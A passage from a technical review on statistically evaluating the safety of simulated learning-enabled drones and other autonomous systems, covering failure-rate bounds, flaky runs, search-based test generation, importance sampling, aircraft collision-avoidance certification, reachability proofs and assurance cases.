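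Random seeds, the numbers that start a random generator, make it easy to check that two sets of simulated worlds are separate. *Aero-VPA* used seeds 0 to 199 for its training worlds and 1000 to 1011 for the worlds on which it calibrated its thresholds. Seeds can also cause accidental duplicates. If ten computers start from the same seed and each make 100 runs, the batch contains 1,000 runs but only 100 different layouts. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate would appear to be 0.3%, but the correct figure is 2.95%. Window positions drawn from a continuous range almost never coincide by chance, so the developers can find this mistake by looking for repeated positions in the log.

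Retraining after the test creates a policy that nobody has tested, even if the code and the training layouts stay the same. After a million training steps, three copies of AirDreamer that differed only in their random seed collided in 29.7% of test episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points between copies. A different set of 1,560 episodes would typically change the collision rate by only about 1.2 points. *ScanDreamer*'s own policy was much more consistent, at 3.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but its developers could learn this only by training and testing several copies.

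### Runs that are missing from the count

Simulators sometimes crash or hang. Deleting those runs does no harm if the failures have nothing to do with the flight, but a physics engine may become unstable precisely when two bodies collide at speed. Suppose the simulator crashes in two of the 100 window runs. Dropping them leaves 98 clean runs and a bound of 3.0%, while counting both as collisions gives a bound of 6.2%. A cautious developer would report 6.2% unless the logs show that the vehicle was nowhere near the wall.

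Timeouts can remove many runs from a batch. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, generated obstacle layouts to test PX4-Avoidance, PX4's camera-based avoidance system. In one set of 100 simulations, 17 exceeded the 500-second limit. A claim based on the other 83 would cover only flights that finish within that limit.

A few missing runs can matter when failures are rare. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 107 test cases nine times each, which should produce 963 flight logs, but analysed only 956. The seven missing logs hardly matter in that study, which concerned the link between erratic control and unsafe flight. But suppose developers made 963 independent runs, lost the results of seven and found no collisions in the rest. The upper bound on the collision rate would be 0.3% if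 they dropped the missing runs and 1.4% if they counted all seven as collisions.

### Simulations that do not repeat

With many simulators, the same layout and seed can produce a collision in one run and a clean pass in the next. Software testers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists the causes for a wheeled robot simulated in Gazebo, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, delays in messages between programs, and variation in the neural network's response time. The control loop can then enlarge these small differences.

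Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely, and most come from driving simulators. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. For drones, Shrinah and colleagues give figures from a testing competition that simulated each layout three times because of flakiness. Repeated simulation confirmed 58 of the 60 layouts that their own generator had flagged as dangerous, but only 43 of 56 and 40 of 60 from two others. Some of that difference may come from how each generator judged danger.

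A bound on the failure probability can still hold when the simulator is random. If every run has a new layout and counts once, the probability includes the simulator's own variation. The bound becomes unreliable when developers treat inconsistent results as errors and remove them. Khatiri and colleagues note that such results are most common in borderline scenarios, where a small disturbance could also cause a real collision.

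Suppose the window policy collides half the time at 3% of window positions and never elsewhere, so its failure probability is 1.5%. If the developers rerun every collision and ignore those that do not recur, they will measure 0.75%. If they discard all the inconsistent positions, they will measure zero. The driving-test dataset excluded its flaky cases, which were 1% to 5% of the tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that there are few remedies other than discarding such cases. One alternative is to run each test in two simulators and trust only the results on which both agree. This helps find dependable failures, but a failure rate based only on those results would again leave out the borderline cases.

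Averaging can also hide collisions. The drone competition averages the smallest clearance over three simulations of each layout, which is reasonable for ranking test generators. But clearances of −2, 10 and 10 cm average 6 cm, even though the vehicle hit the obstacle in one of the three runs. To estimate a failure probability, the developers should count individual runs and use the design effect to account for repeated runs of the same layout.

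### What developers should report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robotics papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. For a batch of simulated flights, a reader needs at least the items in this table, which has example entries for the window test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of sampling | 100 windows, one run at each, with the centre drawn uniformly within 1 m of the nominal point |
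| Exclusions | 100 runs started and 100 counted; no crashes, reruns or discarded layouts |
| Policies tried | 20 trained; this one chosen on an earlier batch and not changed since |
| Seeds | 0–9,999 for training and 50,000–50,099 for this test, each used once |
| Failure criterion | Any contact between the vehicle's body and the wall, checked at every physics step; timeouts listed separately |

With these entries, a reader can recalculate the bound for a different unit, count the excluded runs as failures, or correct for the number of policies. If the developers do not say how many policies they tried, the reader cannot tell whether to use 2.95%, 5.8% or a higher figure.

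The failure criterion needs care because a batch without collisions can still include runs that never reached the goal. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), none of the 300 runs on random layouts ended in a collision, but in every run that did not reach the goal, the vehicle got stuck at the edge of an obstacle's safety zone.

Thresholds also differ between studies. Shrinah and colleagues call a layout critical if the average smallest clearance is below 1.5 m. Khatiri and colleagues call a flight unsafe if it comes within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that at least two of three human judges considered risky. Every flight through a 60 cm window would fail under either rule.

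People can disagree even about a single run. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated with the cup and then tipped it over on the table. Of three team members who watched, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria before the test and that someone else judge the runs, to expose gaps in the wording.

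Developers should also record the versions of the simulator and autopilot, as Shrinah and colleagues do for their simulator, and rerun a few fixed layouts after any change. Fixed conditions proved useful to Kress-Gazit and colleagues when their laboratory was reorganised. Their shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting conditions before the move, but it failed all eight runs from the same four afterwards.

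## Can rare failures be found or measured with fewer runs?

If the window policy collides at one window position in 1,000, 100 random runs have a 90% chance of missing every such position. Developers can often do better by choosing where to look instead of drawing every layout at random, but they first have to decide between falsification and estimation. Falsification means searching for layouts or disturbances that make the system fail, which can show that a failure exists. Estimation means working out how often failures occur.

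### Why a search gives no failure rate

One collision disproves the claim that the policy never collides, but the collision rate could still be one in ten runs or one in ten million. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues call it trivial to show that a system can fail in an unstructured environment such as city traffic, so they prefer to measure how often failures occur and identify which kinds are most likely.

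Developers can learn a little more from a collision by testing the positions around it. If the collisions fill a strip covering 0.1% of the range, the failure probability is at least 0.1%, and higher if there are other strips.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The upper bounds for random batches require independent draws from the layout distribution, but a search picks each layout based on earlier results. Suppose the policy's clearance shrinks gradually to 3 cm as the window moves left, while on the right the policy flies well until it suddenly fails in the last 2% of the range. A search that follows the falling clearance goes left and stays there. It could make 10,000 runs without a collision, and anyone who treated them as random draws would report an upper bound of 0.03% for a policy that fails 2% of the time. If the first 100 runs were random draws and none collided,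 they would still support the usual bound of 2.95%, but the other 9,900 would not lower it.

### The UAV Testing Competition

Since 2024, software testers have compared search methods for testing drones in an annual contest run by the SBFT workshop and later also by the ICST conference. In ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, entrants submit programs meant to generate diverse and effective tests of the camera-based PX4-Avoidance system. A test bench called Aerialist builds the simulated world, starts the autopilot code, flies the mission and extracts the log.

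The entrants' programs may change only the obstacles. Under the rules in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024), a program places up to four boxes on the ground, all taller than the flight height. The boxes may not overlap, must leave the vehicle a way through, and must fit into a fixed area, which is 70 m by 40 m according to Shrinah and colleagues. Each program could simulate 200 layouts per mission in 2024 and 100 in the two later years.

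A simulation earns 5 points if the clearance is below 25 cm, 2 points if it is between 25 cm and 1 m, and 1 point if it is between 1 m and 1.5 m. The score of a layout is

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

so a layout with four boxes scores a quarter as much as an equally dangerous one with two. Layouts with only two boxes are also easier to set up for a real flight, as Khatiri and colleagues point out.

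The organisers also reward diversity, since otherwise a program could find one dangerous layout and submit twenty slight variations of it. In 2025, diversity counted for a quarter of the ranking, and the organisers measured it by how much the boxes in different layouts overlapped. In 2026 it counted for half, split equally between variety in the layouts and in the resulting flight paths.

*SBFT tool competition 2025* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) reports five submissions across the two venues that year. Shrinah and Eder (2025) describe the overall winner, a random generator with a filter, in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. In 2026 the two venues ranked their entrants separately, but Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the scores on three common missions and added a newer generator of their own. The table shows their 2026 results, with a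 rank for each mission. As before, "dangerous" means an average clearance below 1.5 m.

| Generator | Layouts confirmed as dangerous | Ranks for failures | Ranks for varied layouts | Ranks for varied flight paths | Overall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 | 6.50 |
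| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 4, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 9.75 |

The generator with the most varied layouts produced some of the least varied flights, which means many of its different-looking layouts led to much the same manoeuvre. TLQD's dangerous layouts, by contrast, led to the widest range of flight paths, although they made up only about a third of its total. Developers who want to find several distinct faults might prefer TLQD to the overall winner.

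### Cheaper models for choosing tests

A full simulation of one layout can take several minutes, so most of the successful generators are designed to avoid simulating harmless layouts. Shrinah and Eder knew that the tested planner favours headings close to the direction of the goal, so they placed one box across the path and a second at right angles behind it. The vehicle then has to fly an S-shaped route close to both.

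They check each candidate in a simplified simulator before running it in the full one. The simplified simulator runs the same planner but replaces the flight dynamics with straight-line motion at up to 3 m/s, and is about ten times faster.

Another way to run fewer simulations is to train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict their results. Shrinah and colleagues trained theirs on 2,716 full simulations of a single straight mission with random obstacle layouts. It takes ten numbers that describe two boxes and predicts the clearance. It also works for other missions because a box 2 m to the left of a northbound path poses the same geometric problem as a box 2 m to the left of an eastbound one. The software rotates and shifts each new mission to match the one in the training data. The network then screens thousands of candidate layouts, and only the most promising go to the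 full simulator.

With this filter, 375 of 900 simulations (42%) were dangerous, compared with about 10% for the random generator that produced the training data. At that 10% rate, finding 375 dangerous layouts at random would take about 3,840 simulations. The surrogate took 3,616, including the training runs, so it saved very little over the first three missions. The saving grows with each further mission that reuses the same network.

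However, the network was less accurate when reused on different missions. Its typical error was 0.50 m on layouts like those in its training data and 0.71 m on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once. On missions that cross the area two or three times, where the vehicle can meet the same boxes again from another direction, the error rose to about 1.4 m, nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold.

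The competition is better evidence about search methods than about learning-enabled quadrotors, because PX4-Avoidance relies on a conventional planner. The S-shaped trap exploits a known rule in that planner, and a neural policy may have no such rule. A surrogate should be easier to apply to a neural policy, since it needs only layouts and clearances. With either method, the hit rate depends on the test generator. The same autopilot came dangerously close to obstacles in 10% of one set of simulations and 42% of another, and neither figure predicts how often it would do so in use.

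### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of disturbances during the run, such as gusts or sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing trains a second learner, an adversary, to choose these disturbances at every time step. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, reward the adversary as follows:

- At each step, it receives log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability density of the disturbance *a* that it chose.
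- If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

If the disturbances are independent, their log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary scores best when it causes a collision through the most likely sequence it can find.

Suppose the window policy's estimate of the window's position has a normally distributed random error in each image, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. An error of *z* standard deviations lowers the log-probability by *z*²/2. One error of 20 cm lowers it by 8, while ten errors of 4 cm in the same direction lower it by 3.2 in total. If both sequences would cause a collision, the second is about 120 times as likely, and the adversary should learn to produce it. This ranking depends on the noise model. Real camera errors often persist from one image to the next,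 which would make the ten small errors even more likely.

Warner and colleagues applied this method to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs, and in all 200 runs of two variants in which the cut-in distance was 5 m longer or shorter.

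Most of the first method's collisions followed a similar pattern, however, a weakness known as mode collapse. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. It caused collisions in only nine of 300 runs (3%), and each collision took about 20 times as much computing to find, but the collisions were more varied and came from noise that was much more likely to occur. Under the braking limits Warner and colleagues used, four of the nine collisions were physically unavoidable, and the other five were failures of the planner.

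The same truck planner collided in 0%, 95% and 3% of runs, depending on how the noise was chosen. Only the 0% comes from plain draws, and it supports an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate for this scenario and noise model. The collisions found by the other two methods show that the true rate is not zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can measure a rate while still concentrating on dangerous cases. It draws those cases more often than they occur and reweights the results to correct for it. The failure probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), the chance of drawing each layout times the chance of a collision on it. If the developers draw layouts from a different distribution *g*, they can write the same sum as

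Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from *g* in which each collision counts as *w* = *p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) instead of 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as *g* is above zero wherever a collision is possible.

Suppose the window policy always collides when the window is in the outermost 0.1% of positions (the last millimetre at either end of its 2 m range) and never collides elsewhere. The developers don't know this, but they suspect that collisions happen near the edges. They draw half the runs from the whole range, as before, and half from the outer 2% (the last 2 cm at either end). This makes each outer position 0.5 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.5 times as likely as before, so a collision there has a weight of 1/25.5, or 0.039. Every other position is half as likely as before and has a weight of 2.

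If all collisions have the same weight *w* and the failure probability is *q*, the variance of one weighted result is *wq* − *q*²:

- Plain sampling: 0.001 − 0.001² = 0.000999
- Weighted sampling: 0.001/25.5 − 0.001² = 0.0000382

The weighted scheme's estimate has about 26 times less variance than plain sampling's, so plain sampling would need about 26,000 runs to match the precision of 1,000 weighted runs. In 1,000 plain runs, the developers would see one collision on average, and 37% of such batches would contain none. The typical error of the estimate would be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure probability itself. In 1,000 weighted runs, they would see about 25 collisions, and the typical error would be 0.02 points.

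If the suspicion is wrong and the dangerous 0.1% lies in the middle of the range, each collision has a weight of 2. The variance is then 2 × 0.001 − 0.001², or about 0.002, twice that of plain sampling. About 61% of 1,000-run batches would contain no collision.

The loss is only twofold because half the runs still cover the whole range. If only 1% of all runs did, a collision in the middle would have a weight of 100. About 99% of 1,000-run batches would give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others would give 10%. If every run came from the outer 2%, no run would test the middle, and every batch would give an estimate of zero however many runs it had. Developers would also see no variation in the results that might alert them to the problem.

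### Adapting the sampler

The ideal sampler would draw only layouts that cause collisions, in their natural proportions. Every batch would then give the exact collision probability, but building such a sampler requires already knowing that probability. Several methods approximate this sampler in stages.

In the cross-entropy method, the developers choose a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width. They draw some layouts, keep those with the smallest clearances, fit the distribution to them, and repeat until collisions are common. Then they run a final weighted batch. A single bell curve may cover only one edge of the window's range, so the family has to be flexible enough to cover several separate failure regions.

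Splitting divides a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of runs have a clearance below 5 cm, 10% of those are below 2 cm and 10% of those end in a collision, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. To estimate each share, the software keeps the layouts whose clearance fell below the previous threshold and changes them slightly at random to produce new ones. Bridge sampling is similar but replaces the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Sinha and colleagues' 2020 version also follows the slope of the safety score towards failures and uses a neural network to reshape the search space.

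In the comparison, each method used the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the failure rate. The table gives the typical error over ten trials as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Simulated system | True failures per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Learned racing driver | about 1 | 98% | 90% | 35% |
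| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill, where the failure region has an irregular shape that small random changes explore poorly. On a simple test problem, the adaptive methods beat plain sampling only at failure rates below about 1 in 1,000. Developers who want to support a claim of a 1% failure rate for the window policy can therefore use plain sampling.

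The extra effort makes more sense when two policies look equally good. The racing policy in the table and another policy had almost the same average reward, 899 and 903, but the second failed badly about two and a half times as often.

### Upper bounds from weighted runs

An estimate alone does not give an upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound used for plain batches needs results that are either 0 or 1, and weighted results are not. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows for the weights:

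upper bound = *Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/δ)/*n*) + 7*W* ln(2/δ)/(3(*n* − 1))

Here *Z* is the average weighted result, *V* the sample variance of the weighted results, *n* the number of runs, 1 − δ the confidence level and *W* the largest possible weight. To keep *W* small, the developers draw a share α of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the original distribution, which is called a defensive mixture. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). The developers must fix this mixture before they draw the runs used in the estimate.

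The method first searches for the region where failures seem likely, then uses a weighted batch of runs to measure the failure rate. Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller. The quadrotor had to be above 0.92 m after the first second and stay below 1.5 m throughout. They made one million runs, 15% of them from the suspected region, and accepted a one-in-a-million chance that their upper bound on the failure probability would be false. The weighted runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the same number of plain runs. The true failure probability was about 1.37%.

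The weighted bound is much closer to the true value, but a 1.4% failure rate is high enough for plain sampling to measure well. The map also missed some failures, which limited how much the sampler could rely on it.

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate with far fewer runs than it needs for a strong guarantee. For small batches, the formula can even give a looser bound than plain sampling. In the window example with failures at the edge, 1,000 weighted runs with typical results give a 95% bound of 0.1% + 0.05% + 1.72%, or about 1.9%, while one collision in 1,000 plain runs gives 0.47%. The last term shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the weighted bound matches the plain one only when both use about 200,000 runs. A better formula could close only part of this gap. About 490 of the 1,000 weighted runs fall outside the outer 2%, and even if none of them fails, they are too few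 to rule out a failure rate of 0.6% there.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has used these methods for decades to test systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The current system on airliners, TCAS, applies rules written by experts. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best manoeuvre in a table that a computer has optimised in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers tested both and how regulators came to accept them.

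The tests start from an encounter model, which describes how aircraft behave when they come close to each other and serves the same purpose as the layout distribution. For ACAS X, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted one statistical model to the starting conditions and another to the changes between time steps. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. Researchers can sample any number of new encounters from them in realistic proportions. For new types of aircraft without such records, developers have to rely on expert judgement.

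The simulator then runs each encounter with and without the avoidance system. It counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, so they are easier to measure than collisions. Counting them also lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

The main safety measure for a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Earlier studies estimated that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold (a ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft has it and 62-fold (about 0.016) if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. Because both probabilities come from the same encounter model, an error in the total number of encounters does not affect the ratio, but an error in the mix of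 encounters can.

Near mid-air collisions are still rare, so developers sample dangerous encounters more often than they occur and reweight the results to correct for this. Separately, they use adaptive stress testing to find weaknesses. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the method's first applications.

Regulators relied on committee review of ACAS X as well as its simulated results. The design team regularly presented its simulated safety and alert figures to two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, whose committees include regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers. The committees also discussed independent evaluations, which others in the field often ran. Once the members agreed, the organisations published a standard containing the decision logic, and aviation authorities based their approval of individual products on that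 standard.

The team behind the airliner version of ACAS X used flight tests to check and update the simulation tools. It flew 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure a rare failure rate. A nine-month trial in ordinary traffic then led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, so researchers and regulators can keep looking for problems after approval.

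Even so, an encounter model covers only the behaviour its developers included. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as an example of behaviour that differed from the system's internal assumptions.

A developer of the window policy could copy much of this process but would first need records of real windows and flights to replace the uniform range. Approval may also be harder. ACAS X stores its decisions in a fixed table that every manufacturer can reproduce, but Katz and colleagues expect systems that include neural networks to need new certification processes.

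## What can proofs and guarantees add to a batch of runs?

A proof can support a claim about all cases, whereas a batch of random runs supports a claim only about most of them. With 95% confidence, the window policy collides at no more than 2.95% of the windows the simulator draws. If the developers proved that the policy clears every window position in the range, its failure probability would be zero under every layout distribution on that range, and the claim would need no confidence level. But a proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and current methods succeed only with fairly simple models.

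### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a given range of starting states. The software stores the range as a geometric shape, such as a box. At each control step, it passes the shape through the neural network to get all possible commands, then through the equations of motion to get all possible next states. If none of the shapes touches an obstacle, no trajectory in the model can collide.

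A network distorts these shapes in complicated ways, so the software encloses each result in a slightly larger, simpler shape. The proof stays valid because the larger shape still contains every true state, but the excess can build up. Suppose a vehicle is within 40 cm of its target and each command halves the remaining distance. Software that treats the position and the correction as unrelated adds their ranges, ±40 cm and ±20 cm, and gets ±60 cm. After ten steps, the computed range is ±23 m, while the true range is about ±0.4 mm.

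Several tools avoid much of this growth with shapes called zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre *c* and direction vectors *g*₁, *g*₂, …, and contains every point *c* + β₁*g*₁ + β₂*g*₂ + … with each β between −1 and 1. In the example, the position is 40β cm and the correction is 20β cm with the same β, so the new position is exactly 40β − 20β = 20β cm. A linear layer of a network turns one zonotope exactly into another. For each curved function between layers, the software encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds a direction vector to cover the gap.

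A yearly competition compares such tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor benchmark with 12 state variables for position, velocity, tilt and rotation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons receives all 12 variables and issues new commands every 0.1 s. The quadrotor starts level, with each position coordinate within 0.4 m of zero and each velocity coordinate within 0.4 m/s of zero. It must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds.

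The tool CORA proved this for the whole starting box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for a box 1% as wide in each of six directions, with a trillionth of the volume. On the full box its result was "unknown", which *POLAR-Express* (2023) defines as a computed set too large to prove or disprove the property. An unknown result is therefore not evidence of danger. On a double-pendulum problem, CORA's result was also unknown, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both produced a proof.

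For the altitude task, CORA took 33 seconds to produce a proof that covers all the starting states, including those that any number of random runs would miss. But the proof applies to a model with no obstacles, wind, drag or sensor noise, and a vehicle that weighs exactly 1.4 kg. Small changes to a model can reverse the result. Three tools proved that a network keeps a single pendulum within its limits when the network updates its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation with the same network.

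### Larger networks and camera images

The networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Other tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, but closed-loop analysis has to repeat the calculation at every control step, and the excess in the computed bounds can grow each time. The quadrotor benchmark has 50 control steps, while a window policy running at 30 Hz would have 150 in a five-second run. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps are one reason most tools failed on a cart-and-pole problem with a step every 0.02 s. CORA solved it only with the starting range shrunk to 40% of its width in each direction.

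Training can make a network easier to verify. In one benchmark, a ground robot drives around a square obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second network.

Proofs are also harder when the policy uses a camera, because the software needs the set of all images the camera could record from a range of positions. Even a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 values. If the software bounds each pixel separately, the set also includes impossible images, such as one in which the window's left edge has moved but its right edge hasn't. If the policy fails on any of those images, the proof fails too.

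*Abstract Rendering* (2025) addresses the first step. Its method computes a set that encloses every image a camera could produce from a continuous range of positions, in scenes made of up to 750,000 soft-edged blobs called Gaussian splats. It runs 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which used surface meshes. A proof for the window policy would still have to pass these image sets through the network and the flight dynamics at every time step.

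Using sets of possible states can also improve control when the proof is incomplete. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor carrying a swinging load through a gate. A network compresses the 16 state variables into eight, and a controller adjusts the commands to keep three safety scores above zero. The quadrotor avoided collisions in one of five passages when the controller calculated the scores for the single most likely state, and in all five when it used the worst case over all states compatible with the sensor errors.

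A formal guarantee for this system would also have to account for the compressed model's error. Wu and colleagues report that this error exceeds the available margin for all three scores, so the guarantee does not yet extend to the simulated vehicle. The evidence for safety is therefore the five clean passages, which give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure probability.

### Contracts and assurance cases

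Developers can prove some claims about a system, test others and state what they assume. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds such cases and calculates the resulting probability.

In ScenicProver, the argument consists of assume-guarantee contracts. A contract for a position sensor might guarantee an error below 30 cm, assuming good satellite reception. A run breaks the contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract: simulated runs, evaluated with the exact binomial bound; a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean; or a statement from the developers that they assume the contract holds.

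If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, by the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. In a car-braking example, the perception system is accurate in at least 95.59% of cases, and the developers assume that the brakes work as specified in at least 99%. The whole car then meets its requirement in at least 94.59% of cases. The confidence levels multiply, so two claims at 99.9% give one at 99.8%.

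The drone study uses a simulated quadrotor that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and must move closer whenever it is far enough away. It has two position sensors, satellite navigation and visual-inertial odometry, which estimates position from camera images and an inertial sensor. The argument for safe flight has four steps:

1. With good satellite reception and horizontal wind up to 6 m/s, both sensors are accurate to within 30 cm. Vin and colleagues assume this, as a manufacturer's specification might state it.
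2. A filter takes the median of the two readings and its own previous output, which preserves the 30 cm limit. They prove this in Lean.
3. The controller limits the approach speed according to the measured distance. At 4.2 m from the wall it allows at most 1 m/s, and at 3.2 m it allows none. They prove this too.
4. In crosswinds up to 5 m/s and vertical winds up to 2 m/s, the quadrotor follows its commands to within a stated error. They assume this, on the grounds that wind-tunnel tests could establish it.

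Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to prove, and Lean checks every step, so a faulty proof would not pass.

These rated conditions cover 53% of the scenes that the simulator draws. ScenicProver counts those scenes as successes without simulating them and spends all its computing time on the other 47%. After eight hours, it gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the probability of correct behaviour. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 99.61%. Both bounds hold with 99.9% confidence.

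The logs record 1,752 runs of whole-system testing without a failure. The combined method completed 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 scenes without simulating them. Those extra scenes lowered the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.39% to 0.19%. Whole-system testing would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same bound.

The improvement depends on three assumptions, one for each sensor and one for the response to commands. If each holds in only 99.9% of the rated scenes, the guarantee for those scenes drops to 99.7% and the overall bound to about 99.65%, hardly better than whole-system testing. If an unexpected sensor fault causes a crash in 1% of the rated scenes, the true failure probability is at least 0.53%, almost three times the stated bound. More simulation with the tool would never reveal the fault, because the tool skips the rated scenes.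 A whole-system batch of 1,752 runs would almost certainly reveal it, provided the simulator reproduced the fault.

The drone study also uses no trained network. Each sensor reading is the true position plus a modelled error, and the controller is a short formula. A learned camera system would probably have no manufacturer's error limit, so its developers would have to measure one. Vin and colleagues leave the sim-to-real gap to future work.

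With contracts, developers who retrain a network have to repeat only the tests and proofs that involve it, whereas a batch of whole-system runs loses its value after any change.

### Checking a perception model in a new place

A contract for a camera network might hold in the building where the developers measured its errors and fail in the next one. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee that weakens when this happens. Their method has three steps:

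1. The developers record how often the network makes errors of each size in each region of the state space. They store each frequency as an interval, since a finite sample can't determine it exactly.
2. A program called a model checker combines these intervals with the known controller and equations of motion. It computes the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any frequencies within the intervals could produce.
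3. In the new environment, the developers collect more data and calculate the probability that the network's true error frequencies there also lie within the intervals.

The third step is Bayesian. Suppose the original building gave an interval of 95% to 99% for how often the network locates the window to within 5 cm, and in a new building the network succeeds in 960 of 1,000 images. With a uniform prior, the probability that its true success rate in the new building lies in that interval is about 92%. If it succeeds in 96 of 100 images, the probability is only 57%, because the smaller sample leaves more doubt. If it succeeds in 90 of 100, the probability is about 1%.

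If the model checker had proved a 97% chance of safe behaviour, the developers could claim at least 0.92 × 0.97, or 89%, for the new building in the first case. In the last case they could claim almost nothing from the old proof, though the policy might still be safe there. A distribution-shift detector would only flag that the images had changed.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car builds up momentum to climb a hill and a network reads the car's position from images. The third step reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. A quadrotor has many more state variables, so there are many more regions and intervals to estimate. The developers would also need the vehicle's true position for every new image, so they would have to take measuring equipment into each building.

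### PAC-Bayes training

The usual bounds on a policy's failure rate require fresh layouts, because the policy may have adapted to the ones it trained on. PAC-Bayes methods (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use the training layouts instead. They take the failure rate measured on those layouts and add a penalty for the adaptation, which gives an upper bound.

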